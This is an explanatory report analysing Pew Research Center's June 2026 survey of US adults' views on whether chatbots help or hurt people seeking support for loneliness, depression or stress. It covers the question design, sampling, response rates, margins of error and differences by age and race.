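# Pew's 2026 survey on whether chatbots help or hurt people seeking mental health support

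## What Pew asked and what Americans answered

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults whether AI chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. More adults said "hurt" than "help" on all three, by about twenty percentage points each for loneliness and depression and by seven for stress. Roughly three in ten were not sure. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) reported the results on 25 August 2026 in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*.

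These figures measure public opinion. Pew did not follow people who use chatbots for support, so the survey does not show how they fare.

Pew Research Center is a nonprofit subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. It describes its work as nonpartisan and "nonadvocacy", meaning it makes no policy recommendations, and it does no work for hire. The adults who answered the survey belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group whose members it recruits at random.

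### General-purpose, companion and therapy chatbots

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a written or spoken conversation. Pew gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples. All three are general-purpose chatbots, which people use to look things up, draft letters or write code. They will also reply to someone who says they are too worried to sleep. A companion chatbot, such as those on Character.AI, plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. A therapy chatbot is one that its makers have designed and tested to deliver psychological treatment.

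The line between companion and general-purpose chatbots is blurry in practice. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots that only do customer service or office work, video-game characters that cannot talk about mental health or anything else outside the game, and simple voice assistants in speakers. The definition does not depend on how a company markets its product, so a general-purpose chatbot with a warm manner and a memory of past conversations might also meet it.

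The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) groups these products by what their makers claim for them. It puts ChatGPT and Character.AI in one group because neither product's maker claims to have built it for mental health, although people use both for companionship. Wellness apps such as Woebot and Sonia are in another group. Their developers built them to help with stress or emotional well-being but make no medical claims, so US regulators do not treat them as medical devices.

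A chatbot whose maker says it can diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder would need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Wright (2025) knew of no chatbot with this clearance when presenting *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* to an FDA advisory committee. By July 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Americans who pictured somebody using a chatbot for depression in June 2026 were therefore probably thinking of a general-purpose chatbot, a companion or a wellness app.

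The American Psychological Association says people use such products anyway because therapists are in short supply, some patients lack adequate insurance and chatbots cost little. It adds that some people want to avoid the shame of asking for help, or prefer to deal with their problems alone. It advises that a chatbot may supplement care from a qualified professional but should not replace it.

### Loneliness, depression and stress

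Pew asked about each of the three separately, and they are different problems. The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the connections a person wants and those the person has. Social isolation is an objective lack of connections, so a person can have one without the other. A chatbot could ease someone's loneliness for an evening without adding any human contact, and two respondents who agreed that it had done so might still disagree on whether it had helped.

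Depression can be an illness that a clinician diagnoses. Everyone feels low at times, but under the criteria in *Depression*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, a diagnosis requires symptoms for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. One of them must be a depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure in most activities. The main effective treatments are psychotherapy and medication. WHO's *Depression* notes that people with the condition are at increased risk of suicide. A chatbot that keeps a depressed person from seeking treatment could therefore do harm even if every conversation felt pleasant. For someone who has no access to treatment, the relevant comparison is between using a chatbot and going untreated.

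Stress is much more common. WHO's *Stress* (2026) defines it as worry or mental tension caused by a difficult situation, and says that everyone experiences it to some degree and that a little of it is useful. An exam or a quarrel at work can bring it on, and for many people it fades as the situation improves. Most people manage it well, and WHO publishes a self-help guide for it.

The three still overlap. Lonely people are twice as likely to become depressed, according to WHO, and stressful situations can cause or worsen depression. Many of the people Pew's respondents had in mind could have more than one at once.

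Pew did not define any of the words for its respondents. In everyday speech, "depression" can mean anything from a bad week to a severe illness, and the results do not separate adults who were thinking of the illness from those who were thinking of low spirits.

### The question

The exact wording is in the questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew asked whether, in the respondent's view, chatbots "do more to help or hurt" those who turn to them for support, and put the question for loneliness, depression and stress in turn. There were four possible answers for each:

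- help more than hurt
- hurt more than help
- neither help nor hurt
- not sure

Pew shuffled the order of the three troubles for each respondent, and put "help" first for some people and "hurt" first for others. This guards against the order of the options influencing people's answers. Pew also explicitly offered "Not sure" as a choice, both on the web and by telephone. This matters because many people may never have thought about the topic, and without that option some people who have no view pick a side anyway.

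Pew Research Center put the question to everyone in the survey, including the 49% of adults who said they never use an AI chatbot. Many respondents therefore answered without first-hand knowledge.

Pew asked respondents to weigh help against harm without specifying the kind of chatbot or the alternative to using one. An earlier question about use gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, which may have led people to think of general-purpose products, but respondents could also have had a companion app in mind. A chatbot may seem harmful compared with a good therapist or a close friend, but helpful compared with having nobody to turn to.

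Respondents could also choose "hurt more than help" for different reasons. One might believe that chatbots make most lonely users slightly lonelier, while another might believe that they do most users some good but do a few users terrible harm, which outweighs the good. Respondents who thought the good and the harm were both large and about equal had no option that quite fit, because "neither help nor hurt" sounds more like no effect.

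### Where the question appeared

Pew asked the question in a survey on AI and health and published the answers as the second chapter of a report. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) deals mainly with physical and medical matters, such as working out what is causing symptoms, understanding lab results and reading up on treatments. Pew found that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Emotional support was not one of them, and the closest was getting health information that a person is uncomfortable talking about, which 18% of adults gave as a reason.

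The preceding questions could have affected some answers. People who use chatbots for health had just been asked how helpful the information is and how comfortable they would be sharing personal details. Those who never use chatbots skipped those questions and went straight from the question about use to the one about loneliness, depression and stress. Pew did not test whether this affected the results, and there is no strong reason to think the effect was large.

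Kikuchi and colleagues wrote that the results came amid public debate and "high-profile cases". They linked to an April 2026 NPR story on AI and mental health and an August 2025 New York Times article on ChatGPT and suicide. Respondents may well have seen such news before taking the survey, but Pew did not ask what their opinions were based on.

### The answers

The national results, in percentages of all US adults, were as follows.

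| Answer | Loneliness | Depression | Stress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurt more than help | 39 | 36 | 29 |
| Help more than hurt | 19 | 17 | 22 |
| Neither help nor hurt | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| Not sure | 27 | 33 | 31 |

Fewer than 1% gave no answer to any one item, and because of rounding a column may not add up to exactly 100.

More adults answered "hurt" than "help", by 20 points for loneliness, 19 for depression and 7 for stress. Americans lean towards thinking chatbots do harm, but "hurt" was never the majority answer. Even for loneliness, where opinion is most negative, about six in ten adults chose something else.

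Many Americans answered "neither" or "not sure," which together made up 41% of answers on loneliness, 47% on depression and 49% on stress. "Not sure" was the most common answer on stress, but its two-point lead over "hurt" is small enough to be due to chance.

Among adults who took a side, about 67% said "hurt" for loneliness, 68% for depression and 57% for stress. The loneliness and depression results for all adults therefore differ mainly in how many people were unsure. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a share of those who took a side looks more decisive than a share of all adults, so readers need to know which is being reported.

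The share saying "hurt" is ten points lower for stress than for loneliness, but the share saying "help" is only three points higher, so the narrower gap on stress does not mean that the public is enthusiastic about using chatbots for it. Most of the difference is in the "neither" and "not sure" answers. Pew did not ask for reasons. People may see stress as milder and more practical, so that a list of suggestions or help with an overdue task might be enough, whereas a chatbot that offers company to a lonely person can look like a substitute for human company. Other explanations would also fit the numbers.

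National averages also hide some large differences. Older adults were much more often unsure, and Asian adults leaned towards "help" on loneliness and stress.

### Judging other people's use

In June, Pew asked about "people who use them", which for most respondents meant other people. In February 2026, only one in ten adults told Pew they used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Such users may have drawn on their own experience when they answered the June question, but Pew asked about chatbot users in general, not whether a chatbot had helped or hurt them personally.

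People tend to give more positive answers when Pew asks about their own use. Kikuchi and colleagues report that in the June survey, 47% of those who use chatbots for health said the information they get is extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and only 5% said it was not too or not at all helpful. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* found that respondents to the February survey also leaned towards saying chatbots help rather than hurt people's knowledge and creativity.

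The contrast is suggestive but weaker than it looks. None of those questions was about emotional support, and someone can, without contradiction, trust a chatbot to explain a blood test and still think it bad for a lonely stranger. Current users are also a selected group, because people who tried a chatbot and found it useless may have stopped using it and so would not be counted.

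## How the survey was done and how exact its numbers are

Pew Research Center has recruited members of its American Trends Panel by post since 2018, according to the method statement that Kikuchi and colleagues published with the results. It draws random home addresses from a US Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and sends each chosen household a letter and an incentive in advance. Pew asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that selection does not depend on who opens the letter or who most likes surveys. That person completes a recruitment survey and may then be invited to join the panel. Before 2018, Pew recruited members by dialling random telephone numbers.

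Nobody can volunteer for this panel, whereas members of opt-in panels sign themselves up, often for the rewards, and some click through surveys without reading. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew test in which 10% of 11,114 opt-in respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station. In an earlier Pew comparison that Mercer cites, 8% of opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least ten of sixteen questions, many of them about rare characteristics, compared with only 1% to 2% of respondents in randomly recruited panels.

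Panel members could still use AI to fill in the survey for them. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods and innovation, acknowledges this in Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* but sees little financial incentive for it. Each member has only one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month on average, and earns about $11 per survey.

The chatbot question was part of Wave 195 of the panel. The research company SSRS invited 4,069 members and interviewed 3,488 of them between 22 and 28 June 2026, in English or Spanish. Of these, 3,362 answered online and 126 by telephone, which Pew offers because some groups of Americans are reluctant to take surveys online. Pew removed two other people whose answers looked careless.

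Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel, because a sample in proportion to the population would have contained too few to report on separately. Asian adults therefore made up 540 of the 3,488 respondents, or 15%, well above their share of the population. Pew corrects for this by weighting, or counting some people's answers more than others'. Each respondent starts with a weight based on their chance of selection. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population on many characteristics, mostly demographic ones such as age, education and race, but also religion, party, volunteering, frequency of internet use and 2024 vote. Finally, Pew trims the most extreme weights so that a few people cannot sway the result.

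The target population leaves out people living in institutions, such as prisons and nursing homes. In practice the survey also misses adults who speak neither English nor Spanish.

### Why the response rate is both 86% and 3%

Pew reports two response rates for this survey, and both are correct. One, 86%, is the share of the 4,069 invited panel members who completed it. Most of the others never logged on or never answered the phone. A high rate is expected because everyone invited had already agreed to take surveys.

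The 3% response rate is measured from the original letters and telephone calls. About 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active in June 2026. Multiplying these by the 86% response rate for this survey gives 0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86, or about 0.03, so roughly 30 of every 1,000 people approached answered the question about chatbots.

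Not all of the rest refused. Pew Research Center's *What is the American Trends Panel (ATP)?*, an older description of the panel, says that Pew removes members who become inactive or skip the annual profile survey, and occasionally some from overrepresented groups, such as the highly educated.

A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who respond give different answers than the missing people would have. The bias in an unweighted percentage equals the share of people who are missing multiplied by the difference between the two groups' answers. If 39% of respondents said chatbots hurt lonely people, but only 34% of everyone else would, a survey with an 80% response rate would be one point too high. At a 3% response rate, it would be almost five points too high, which is nearly the full difference between the groups.

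Weighting corrects for differences between respondents and the population only as far as the weighted characteristics account for them. Weighting on internet use helps because people who are seldom online may be harder to recruit and less familiar with chatbots. But Pew does not weight on loneliness, depression or chatbot use. If severely depressed people are less likely to answer surveys, and if they also see chatbots differently from other people of the same age, education and politics, some error will remain, and Pew's published figures are not enough to calculate its size.

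Elections offer a rough check on polling in general, because polls can be compared with the results. Pew Research Center (2020) notes that final national polls in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton an average lead of three points in the popular vote, and she won it by two. In 2018 the final polls put the Democrats seven points ahead in the vote for the House of Representatives, and they won it by nine. These are averages over many polls, and single polls are less accurate. Pew's chatbot survey can't be checked this way, because there will never be an official count of what Americans think about chatbots and loneliness.

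### How exact the leads are

Pew gives a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for the full sample. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that if Pew ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within that distance of the true figure. In the survey, 39% said "hurt" for loneliness, but the figure for the whole population could easily be 38% or 40%. Margins are wider for individual age or racial groups.

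The 1.8-point margin of error applies to the share of people who gave any one answer. The lead of "hurt" over "help" needs its own margin, because a sample with too many people who say "hurt" will probably have too few who say "help".

Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, show how to work it out. Score each respondent +1 for "hurt", −1 for "help" and 0 for anything else. The average score is the lead. If p₁ is the share saying "hurt" and p₂ the share saying "help", the variance of the scores is p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)², and the margin at 95% confidence is:

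1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n]

The effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise, is a better value for n than 3,488. Weighting adds some random variation, so using 3,488 would make the result look too exact. Pollsters usually state the margin of error for an answer given by half the sample, where the margin is widest. In a simple random sample that margin, m, is 0.98/√n, so n = (0.98/m)². With m = 0.018, n is about 2,960, so weighting reduces the survey's precision about as much as losing 500 interviews would.

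For loneliness, p₁ is 0.39 and p₂ is 0.19. The variance is 0.58 − 0.04 = 0.54, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.54/2,960), or 2.6 points. The same steps for all three give:

| | Lead of "hurt" over "help" | Margin of error | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | 20 points | ± 2.6 | 17.4 to 22.6 |
| Depression | 19 points | ± 2.5 | 16.5 to 21.5 |
| Stress | 7 points | ± 2.6 | 4.4 to 9.6 |

All three leads are well beyond their margins of error. On stress, "not sure" was two points ahead of "hurt", but the formula gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for that gap, so it could be due to chance.

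These margins are approximations based on published figures. Pew rounds its percentages to whole numbers, so rounding alone could put each lead off by up to a point. Weighting may also affect this question a little more or less than the survey as a whole. Le and colleagues explain that an exact calculation requires every respondent's answers and weights. Pew's rule of thumb is to double the ordinary margin, which would give 3.6 points. That is too wide here, because only a little over half of respondents chose "hurt" or "help" and the rest affect the variance only through the average.

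Comparing two of the troubles is harder, since the same people answered about both. "Hurt" was three points more common for loneliness than for depression. If people's answers to the two were unrelated, the margin of error on that gap would be about 2.5 points. Many people probably gave the same answer to both, which makes the margin smaller. The difference is probably real, but it is small, and rounding could account for one of the three points.

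The margin of error covers only the error that comes from chance in who was sampled. Kennedy called it a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). Pew Research Center estimated in 2020 that the real error in a poll is often about double the stated margin once nonresponse, gaps in coverage and badly measured answers are included. That estimate concerns election polls and may not apply here, but doubling the margins in the table is a reasonable check. The leads for loneliness and depression easily exceed the doubled margins, and the seven-point lead for stress slightly exceeds its doubled margin of 5.2.

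### What "help" and "hurt" leave open

A larger sample would not fix the ambiguity in the question's wording. Pew did not specify what counts as harm, which chatbots it meant, or what alternative to compare them with, so people who agree on all the facts can give opposite answers.

Pew's survey can record a disagreement about chatbots between people who disagree only about how to weigh good against harm. For example, two sisters might both believe that of every 1,000 lonely people who turn to a chatbot, 700 feel slightly better, 290 notice no difference, and ten cut themselves off from their friends and become seriously ill. One sister answers "help" because more people benefit than are harmed. The other answers "hurt" because she thinks the serious harm to ten people outweighs the slight benefit to 700.

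The sisters may also give different answers because the question doesn't say what chatbots are being compared with. One may picture a widower without visitors and say "help", while the other pictures a student ignoring the flatmates next door and says "hurt". Their answers also depend on whether they are thinking about the effects tonight or next year.

So the 39% is a good estimate of how many Americans would pick "hurt more than help" when asked this question, but a poor estimate of how many hold any particular belief, such as that chatbots make most lonely users lonelier. This limits how far an experiment could settle the matter, because a researcher has to choose a chatbot, a comparison and an outcome to measure, and each of Pew's respondents made those choices without stating them. For example, a trial in which a therapy chatbot did better than a waiting list would not refute a respondent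 who was comparing Character.AI with a good friend.

The loose wording can still be defended. The question is short enough to understand over the telephone, and the public debate is about as loose. A version that specified the product, the severity of the problem and the alternative would have introduced distinctions that some respondents had never made. Pew asked everyone the question about chatbots and mental health support in the same words. It could have measured how much the wording matters by giving different versions to random halves of the sample. The survey already had two randomly assigned groups, only one of which was asked whether doctors should disclose their use of AI.

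### The order of the answers and "not sure"

Pew rotated the order of "help" and "hurt" and always put "neither" and "not sure" at the bottom. Mercer notes that inattentive people in online surveys tend to pick answers near the top of a list. Because of the rotation, their answers should split about equally between "help" and "hurt" and leave the gap between the two about the same. They would slightly raise both shares and lower those for "neither" and "not sure," but this effect is probably tiny in a randomly recruited panel with few careless respondents.

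The answer "neither help nor hurt" only makes sense after respondents have read the other two, which is a good reason to keep it last. Someone who has just said that chatbots hurt people with depression may carry that judgment over to the next problem they are asked about, and shuffling the three problems spreads this effect among them.

People seem to choose "not sure" mostly when they have little to go on, as with how a chatbot affects lonely strangers. Some may also choose it to avoid thinking about a question, but other answers in the same survey suggest that most do not. Pew Research Center found that only 6% were unsure how important it is for a doctor to tell patients about using AI, while 46% were unsure whether any doctor had ever used AI in their own care. On whether AI will mean more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 14% were unsure. If people chose "not sure" mainly to save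 effort, these figures would be much closer together.

Pew Research Center did not offer "not sure" when it asked whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited or more concerned, and only 1% gave no answer. This does not show how removing "not sure" would have changed the answers to the chatbot question, because the subject was different and some of the 37% who chose "equally concerned and excited" may have had no particular opinion.

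If all the unsure respondents had to choose between "help" and "hurt", about 87% of them would need to choose "help" to erase the lead of "hurt" on loneliness. The figure is 79% for depression and only 61% for stress, and a 61% share is not far-fetched. The finding on stress therefore depends much more on how Pew treated unsure respondents.

### What respondents had already answered

Besides the questions about chatbots and health, respondents had already answered at least one about AI in general. Pew Research Center appears to have opened the survey by asking whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI; 52% said more concerned and 9% said more excited. Answering that question first may have made some of the concerned respondents more likely to answer "hurt".

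Everyone was asked the opening question, so there is no comparison group that wasn't. The question may have reminded people of a concern they already had, but it is unlikely to have created that concern, since between 50% and 52% have given the same answer every year since 2023. Pew has released only parts of the questionnaire, leaving out items it has published elsewhere or is holding back, so the full sequence of questions between the opening and the chatbot items is not public.

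Long-standing panel members have also answered earlier surveys about AI. Pew acknowledges that repeated questioning can change how people respond, but says research has found no meaningful effect of this kind on its panel. On a subject this new, the earlier surveys could still have prompted a few members to form an opinion sooner than people outside the panel.

### A single survey, with no split by chatbot use

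Pew has asked about excitement and concern about AI six times since 2021, and it recorded a rise in concern from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. It has asked about chatbots and emotional support only once, so the June result can't show whether opinion is changing or in which direction. A second survey of the same size would detect only fairly large shifts. If it used new respondents, the lead on loneliness would have to change by nearly four points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

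The published results also don't compare people who use chatbots with people who don't. Kikuchi and colleagues report the answers by age and race, and mention modest or no differences by gender, education and income. The national 39% for loneliness could reflect 30% of users and 48% of non-users saying "hurt", or the reverse. The first pattern would suggest that distrust comes mostly from people who haven't used chatbots, and the second that it grows with use.

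Pew already has the data to compare how chatbot users and non-users view chatbots for emotional support. Its sample included 1,919 people who said they use chatbots and more than 1,500 who said they do not, enough for a margin of error under three points in each group. Among adults who are more excited than concerned about AI, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned. Users as a group may therefore also view chatbots for emotional support more favorably than non-users do, although using a chatbot to read a lab result is very different from confiding in it.

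## How answers differed by age and by race

Adults under 30 were the most likely age group to say that chatbots hurt lonely people, and adults aged 65 and over were the least likely. Older adults said so less often because four in ten or more of them were not sure; those who took a side were at least as negative as the young. Uncertainty explains less of the differences by race and ethnicity, which persist among people who took a side. Asian adults leaned towards "help" on loneliness and stress.

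### Answers by age

The table gives the percentages Kikuchi and colleagues published for each age group. The last column, calculated from those rounded figures, is the share who said "hurt" among those who chose either "hurt" or "help".

| | Hurt | Help | Not sure | "Hurt" among those taking a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Loneliness** | | | | |
| 18–29 | 49 | 23 | 15 | 68 |
| 30–49 | 40 | 23 | 25 | 63 |
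| 50–64 | 36 | 19 | 29 | 65 |
| 65 and over | 32 | 11 | 40 | 74 |
| **Depression** | | | | |
| 18–29 | 41 | 23 | 20 | 64 |
| 30–49 | 36 | 20 | 30 | 64 |
| 50–64 | 34 | 15 | 35 | 69 |
| 65 and over | 32 | 8 | 46 | 80 |
| **Stress** | | | | |
| 18–29 | 32 | 30 | 21 | 52 |
| 30–49 | 28 | 25 | 29 | 53 |
| 50–64 | 29 | 20 | 32 | 59 |
| 65 and over | 27 | 13 | 44 | 68 |

Between 12% and 19% of each group said "neither help nor hurt", with no steady trend by age. The share who were unsure varied far more, and was 23 to 26 points higher among the oldest adults than among the youngest. The margin of error on those gaps is about five points. "Not sure" was the oldest group's most common answer on all three problems.

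Older adults were also much less likely to say "help". On depression, only 8% did, compared with 23% of adults under 30. The share saying "hurt" varied less, except on loneliness, where it was 17 points lower in the oldest group than in the youngest. On stress, the difference was five points, within its margin of error of about six.

On stress, people under 50 answered "help" about as often as "hurt", with "hurt" ahead by two or three points, which could easily be chance. "Hurt" led by nine points among people aged 50 to 64 and by 14 among those aged 65 and over. Its seven-point national lead on stress therefore comes mostly from people aged 50 and over, who are also the least likely to use a chatbot.

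### Older adults who took a side

On loneliness, 49% of adults under 30 chose "hurt", compared with 32% of the oldest group, because more of the younger adults chose either "help" or "hurt" (72% versus 43%). Among those who did, the oldest group was more likely to choose "hurt" (74% versus 68%).

If the oldest adults had taken sides as often as the youngest, and their actual split between "help" and "hurt" had stayed the same, 54% of them would have said "hurt" on loneliness, 51% on depression and 42% on stress. All three figures are higher than those for adults under 30. Kikuchi and colleagues accurately describe younger adults as largely pessimistic about chatbots for this kind of support, but the description fits older adults who have a view just as well.

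The calculation assumes that unsure people, if they made up their minds, would divide like others of their age. Pew has not tested this for chatbots, but in an experiment on foreign leaders, it let half of an American sample say they had never heard of the person. Without that option, 34% had some confidence in Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and 42% had not too much. With it, those shares fell by 14 and 17 points. People who had never heard of Modi had apparently been dividing between the two mild answers in nearly the same proportion as everyone else. Guesses about a foreign politician are weak evidence about opinions on chatbots and depression, but they give no reason to expect that unsure people would mostly choose "help".

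The age groups are small enough that chance matters. Pew's margin of error is 4.7 points for adults under 30 and 3.9 for those aged 65 and over, and margins are wider still for the people in each group who took a side. Comparing the oldest with the youngest on the share saying "hurt" among those people gives these approximate gaps:

- loneliness: 6 points, ± 7
- depression: 16 points, ± 7
- stress: 16 points, ± 8

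Older adults who took a side were clearly more negative about depression and stress, but the two groups may not differ on loneliness. Pew's rounding to whole numbers could move each gap by up to two points. That would not change the result for depression or stress, but the largest shift could put the loneliness gap just above its margin of error, so that result is best treated as unresolved. The oldest adults were clearly more negative about loneliness than people aged 30 to 49, by 11 points with a margin of error of about six, though with this many possible comparisons an occasional gap will exceed its margin by chance.

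Leaving out people who were unsure is open to objection, because in the oldest group they outnumber those who said "hurt". An alternative is to include everyone and compare how far "hurt" led "help". Among adults under 30, "hurt" led by 26 points for loneliness, 18 for depression and 2 for stress. Among the oldest adults, it led by 21 points for loneliness, 24 for depression and 14 for stress. By this measure, only the difference on stress is clearly larger than chance would produce. Neither method shows that older adults are clearly less negative than young adults on any of the three.

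### Possible reasons for the uncertainty

Unfamiliarity with chatbots is the obvious explanation. In February 2026, four months before the survey on mental health support, Pew asked 5,119 members of the same panel what they knew about chatbots and whether they used them. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported large gaps between young and old. The percentages below come from that paper, except for the row on people who had heard nothing, which comes from the full report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

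| February 2026 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had heard a lot about chatbots | 66 | 52 | 35 | 20 |
| Had heard nothing about chatbots | 5 | 7 | 11 | 30 |
| Used chatbots | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Used chatbots daily | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| Were extremely or very confident using them | 31 | 23 | 12 | 6 |
| Were not sure how AI will affect society | 8 | 12 | 12 | 21 |

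Three in ten of the oldest adults had never heard of chatbots, so they could hardly judge what chatbots do to a depressed person. This may explain their answers, but nobody outside Pew can check directly, because Pew has not published the June answers by how much people had heard about chatbots.

The closest test of whether uncertainty goes with knowing less comes from another question Pew asked in February, about whether AI would be good or bad for society over the next 20 years. Adults who had heard less about AI were more often unsure. The share was 8% among those who had heard a lot, 16% among those who had heard a little and 50% among those who had heard nothing, although that last group had only 127 people and a margin of error of ten points.

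However, differences in how much people had heard about AI explain only about three points of the 13-point age gap on that question, at least when measured by three broad answers. If uncertainty depended only on awareness, about 12% of the youngest adults and 15% of the oldest would have been unsure, given the rates of 8%, 16% and 50% for the three answers. The actual figures were 8% and 21%.

Lack of awareness could explain more of the age gap on mental health support, because older adults know much less about chatbots than about AI in general. Only 6% of them had heard nothing about AI, while 30% had heard nothing about chatbots. If everyone who had never heard of chatbots answered "not sure" in June, then roughly 14% to 23% of the remaining oldest adults and 11% to 17% of the remaining youngest would have been unsure, depending on the problem, and most of the age gap would be gone. But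 if only half of those who had never heard of chatbots gave that answer, as with AI's effect on society, more than a third of the older adults who did know of chatbots would still have been unsure, compared with fewer than a fifth of the young. These are rough estimates that combine two surveys, and they depend heavily on how many people who had never heard of chatbots answered "not sure", a figure Pew has not released.

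Two other comparisons suggest that familiarity only partly explains the uncertainty. People aged 30 to 49 used chatbots about as much as people under 30, and were no less likely to use them daily, but they were ten percentage points more likely to be unsure on the question about loneliness. In February, 20% of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults, and 41% used them, compared with 66%. Those gaps are about three-fifths as wide as the ones between the oldest and youngest adults. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of uncertainty in June, lower-income adults should have been noticeably less sure than upper-income adults, but Kikuchi and colleagues found modest or no differences by income.

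Older people may simply be more likely to choose "not sure" in surveys generally. Pew's experiment on foreign leaders counts against this, because the youngest respondents were among the most likely to say they had never heard of a leader. But that experiment offered "never heard of this person" rather than "not sure", and older people might be more willing than younger people to admit doubt about something familiar.

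Many older adults evidently distrust AI in general but still hesitate to say how a chatbot affects someone who is lonely. In the same June survey, 59% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 4% were more excited than concerned, compared with 55% and 11% of adults under 30, according to McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

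Other explanations are conjecture, and Pew asked no questions that would separate them. Older adults may seldom meet anyone who confides in a chatbot, since hardly anyone their age does. Some may feel that the question concerns a younger generation, and others may have seen enough depression in friends and family to distrust any general answer. A single survey also can't separate the effects of age from those of birth year, so it gives no basis for predicting that today's 40-year-olds will become less sure as they age.

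### Answers by race and ethnicity

The next table gives the percentages by race and ethnicity from Kikuchi and colleagues, with the lead of "hurt" over "help" and the approximate margin of error for that lead. A minus sign means "help" was ahead. White, Black and Asian adults are those who reported only one race and are not Hispanic, while Hispanic adults may be of any race.

| | Hurt | Help | Not sure | Lead of "hurt" |
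| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Loneliness** | | | | |
| White | 43 | 16 | 28 | 27 ± 3 |
| Hispanic | 35 | 23 | 26 | 12 ± 7 |
| Black | 30 | 21 | 34 | 9 ± 8 |
| Asian | 25 | 37 | 22 | −12 ± 9 |
| **Depression** | | | | |
| White | 39 | 14 | 34 | 25 ± 3 |
| Hispanic | 31 | 22 | 32 | 9 ± 7 |
| Black | 25 | 16 | 40 | 9 ± 7 |
| Asian | 26 | 30 | 27 | −4 ± 9 |
| **Stress** | | | | |
| White | 31 | 19 | 33 | 12 ± 3 |
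| Hispanic | 28 | 26 | 28 | 2 ± 7 |
| Black | 21 | 23 | 36 | −2 ± 8 |
| Asian | 21 | 34 | 25 | −13 ± 9 |

White adults were the most negative group on all three problems, and the only group in which "hurt" was clearly ahead on stress. Hispanic and Black adults leaned much less strongly towards "hurt" on loneliness and depression, and were about evenly split on stress. "Help" was two points ahead among Black adults on stress, but that gap is within the eight-point margin of error, so Pew rightly does not count it as a positive lean.

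Among adults who said chatbots either help or hurt people dealing with loneliness, about 73% of White adults said "hurt", compared with 60% of Hispanic adults, 59% of Black adults and 40% of Asian adults. The pattern is similar for depression and stress, so the differences by race are not mainly due to some groups being more willing to choose "help" or "hurt".

### Asian adults' leaning towards "help"

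Among Asian adults, more said chatbots help than hurt with loneliness (37% to 25%) and stress (34% to 21%). Both leads are only slightly larger than their margins of error of about nine points, and the true lead on loneliness could be anywhere from about three points to 21. The four-point lead on depression is well within its margin of error, so either side could have been ahead. Kikuchi and colleagues call views on depression "more mixed".

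Pew Research Center's rule of thumb, which is to double a group's ordinary margin of error, is too cautious here, as it is for the national leads, because nearly four in ten Asian adults chose neither "hurt" nor "help". Doubling the group's margin of 5.9 points would leave the result on loneliness in doubt.

Even the ordinary margin of error for Asian adults is wide, given that Pew interviewed 540 of them. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 4.2 points. Pew's weights evidently vary a good deal within the group, which makes the result no more precise than the one for the 349 Black adults surveyed.

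A more serious limit is that Pew interviewed people only in English or Spanish, so an immigrant who speaks mainly Vietnamese or Korean could not easily take part. Kikuchi and colleagues warn that their Asian sample consists mainly of English speakers and may not represent all Asian adults. Pew weights Asian respondents by whether they were born in the United States, which helps to get the proportion of immigrants right. But the weighting uses English-speaking immigrants to represent those who speak little English, and the two groups may see chatbots differently. These data cannot show whether including more immigrants who speak little English would strengthen or weaken the lean towards "help".

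The lean fits Pew's other findings about Asian adults and AI. In *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported that 41% of Asian adults in the February survey expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, while 20% expected a negative one. They were the only group more likely to expect a positive effect than a negative one. Asian adults also stood out for their chatbot use, with 70% using chatbots at all and 47% using them daily, compared with 46% and 20% of White adults.

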